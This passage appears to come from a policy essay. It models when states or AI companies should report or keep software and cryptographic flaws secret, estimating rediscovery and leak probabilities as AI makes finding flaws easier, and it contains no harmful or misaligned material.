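If both risks stay constant, the chance that the flaw is still secret after *t* years is [(1 − *r*)(1 − *l*)]^*t*.

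Suppose a holder has 50 flaws in one database and a 10% chance each year of losing the whole database. All the inputs here are assumptions. The 10% is well above the 2% to 3% a year that the crude leak rate gave for any one tool, because that estimate assumed a thief takes only a tenth of the stock. The lowest of the three values of *r* is roughly RAND's yearly rate, the middle one is the midpoint of Herr and Schneier's first estimate, and the highest, 50%, is a guess about a world in which many people have capable models.

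| Found by others each year (*r*) | Exposed within a year, out of 50 | Chance a flaw is still secret after two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 8 | 72% | 44% |
| 17.5% | 13 | 55% | 23% |
| 50% | 28 | 20% | 2% |

Aitel and Tait thought an agency needs two years to make full use of a flaw. If others find half of all flaws each year, an agency would lose four out of five before it finished preparing them. AI presumably speeds up preparation too, so an agency might respond by using its flaws sooner.

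The 50% may be too low for flaws that current models can find. Anthropic's reason for shortening its deadlines, taken literally, implies a better than even chance of exposure every 90 days, or about 94% a year. Aspen Digital reports that open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which anyone can download, now process most of the text that AI systems handle commercially. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of when to release AI systems, the attacker finds the flaw with or without disclosure once searching costs almost nothing.

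Because of leaks, the average yearly loss is a poor guide to any single year. At the lowest value of *r*, the holder loses about three flaws a year in nine years out of ten and all 50 in the tenth, an average of about eight a year. Losing 50 at once would probably do far more than 50 times the damage of losing one, because the same few people have to write and install the patches. Just two flaws in PHP led the BBC to restrict access to its site.

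A holder can reduce this danger by splitting its flaws among several databases. With five databases of ten flaws, each with an independent 10% risk, the average loss stays the same. The chance of losing at least one database in a year rises to 41%, but the chance of losing all five falls to one in 100,000. The databases would need different staff and passwords, or one thief could still steal the contents of all five.

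### When reporting wins

If the holder reports a flaw and the maker patches it, the systems still in danger are those whose owners haven't installed the patch, a share *u* of the total. If the holder stays silent, every system is in danger, but only if the flaw gets out, which happens with probability *E*. If the harm to each exposed system is the same either way, reporting is better when

*E* > *u*

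Suppose 30% of the computers running a program never get the patch. Over one year, *E* is 15%, 26% or 55% at the three values of *r*, so silence is better at the two lower rates and reporting is better at the highest. Over five years, *E* rises to 56%, 77% or 98%, and reporting is better at all three. An agency that plans to keep a flaw secret for years should compare the risks over that whole period, even if its review board looks at the flaw one year at a time.

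This comparison slightly understates the case for reporting because it omits the harm to people who don't install the patch after a secret flaw gets out. Rescorla's formula includes that harm, which makes reporting better when *E* is above *u*/(1 + *u*). If 30% of computers go unpatched, the threshold drops from 30% to 23%, and reporting becomes the better choice within a year at the middle rate too.

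The assumption of equal harm favours reporting, sometimes heavily. A foreign spy who finds a flaw may use it on twenty people, while criminals who learn of it from a patch may attack everyone they can reach. Some finders also report the flaw instead of using it. On the other hand, attackers ignore many patched flaws, so reporting often does less harm than *u* suggests. RAND's rate also leaves out finders who kept quiet.

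The formula also leaves out the value of intelligence. If *H* is the harm from an attack when nobody has a patch, a state should retain a flaw only when the intelligence is worth more than (*E* − *u*) × *H*. Over five years at the lowest rate, with 30% of computers unpatched and *H* at $4 billion, the lower estimate for WannaCry, the intelligence would have to be worth about $1 billion. That figure is probably low, since many computers already had the patch when WannaCry struck. A state could plausibly claim that some flaws pass this test, but an AI company can't, because it collects no intelligence.

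### Equipment that nobody will patch

Some equipment never gets a patch because its maker has gone out of business or stopped supporting it. In a comment on *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, Clive Robinson, who has developed medical equipment, blamed regulators' approval rules for much of this. He recalled waiting up to a year for a test laboratory. Such a wait gives a maker good reason not to change a device that has already passed.

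If nobody can install a patch, *u* is 100%. The chance of exposure can't be higher, so silence always looks better in the formula. This is the strongest case for silence about a software flaw, and it applies to companies as much as to states.

Owners can sometimes take other precautions, though. A commenter on *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) wanted designers to keep industrial systems off public networks altogether. Suppose a public warning about a faulty pump controller persuades 40% of owners to disconnect it, so that *u* is 60%. Over five years, silence is still slightly better at the lowest rate of rediscovery, where *E* is 56%, but the warning is much better at the other two rates.

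A finder who can identify the equipment's owners could often protect the public better by warning them privately than by keeping the flaw secret or publishing it. Hospitals that buy one model of scanner are easier to find than people who own one model of cheap camera. More people will know about the flaw, but warning the right owners may protect most of the equipment before anyone else discovers it.

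### Holding back only the method

Users eventually replace a weak algorithm, so *u*, the share still using it, falls slowly from 100% towards zero. Suppose that *u* falls steadily and reaches zero after eight years, about as long as federal agencies have before their 2035 deadline.

If the finder publishes the method on the first day, the average system is exposed for four years. If the finder warns people but withholds the method, no system is exposed until someone else obtains it. Over the eight years, with the same 10% chance of a leak, the average exposure is then 1.3, 1.9 or 2.9 years at the three rates of rediscovery.

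Withholding the method is therefore safer unless publishing it would make people move much faster. To be safer, publication would have to cut the eight years to under 2.6 at the lowest rate of rediscovery, under 3.8 at the middle rate, and under 5.9 at the highest.

Knowing the details seems to speed people up. Anthropic and OpenAI, who know what is wrong, have cut their timetable from several years to months. But Google and Mozilla hurried after only a vague warning, and a hospital with old equipment probably couldn't finish in under four years even if it knew the details. For now the case for withholding the method looks good, but it gets weaker as rediscovery becomes more likely.

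AI makes a warning more useful to rivals. Schneier wrote in October 2026 that once Apple's engineers know an iPhone flaw exists, they can presumably find and fix it, because AI is very good at such work. AI would likewise help an attacker find the weakness in an algorithm named in a warning. A warning that raised the yearly chance of rediscovery from 17.5% to 50% would still leave people safer than silence if it cut the time needed to replace the algorithm from eight years to under about 5.8.

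Nobody can yet tell which rate is closer to the truth. VandeHei reports that the companies' secret held for months before December, but this is weak evidence for a low rate. Even if others find half of all such weaknesses each year, a secret has about a 72% chance of lasting five months.

The case for withholding is stronger when messages have already been recorded, because publishing the method would let everyone who holds the recordings read them. However, the foreign agencies with the largest collections are also among those most likely to find the method themselves.

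The calculation assumes the replacement algorithm is sound, which is hard to check without the method. NTT's designers left a weakness in FEAL because IBM's knowledge of how to avoid it was secret. Blaze (2026), who co-wrote the lawful hacking paper, argued in November that "We can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers", because cryptography improves when people make inconvenient discoveries. For now, independent cryptographers can't confirm the companies' assurance about the new standards.

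The companies could reduce that risk by letting a few outsiders read the work in confidence. Telling all 21 members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group would create about a 2.5% chance that one of them talked within five years, based on the more pessimistic of Grimes's two figures. An intruder might also break into a member's computer, so the group would have to read the papers on machines that the companies control.
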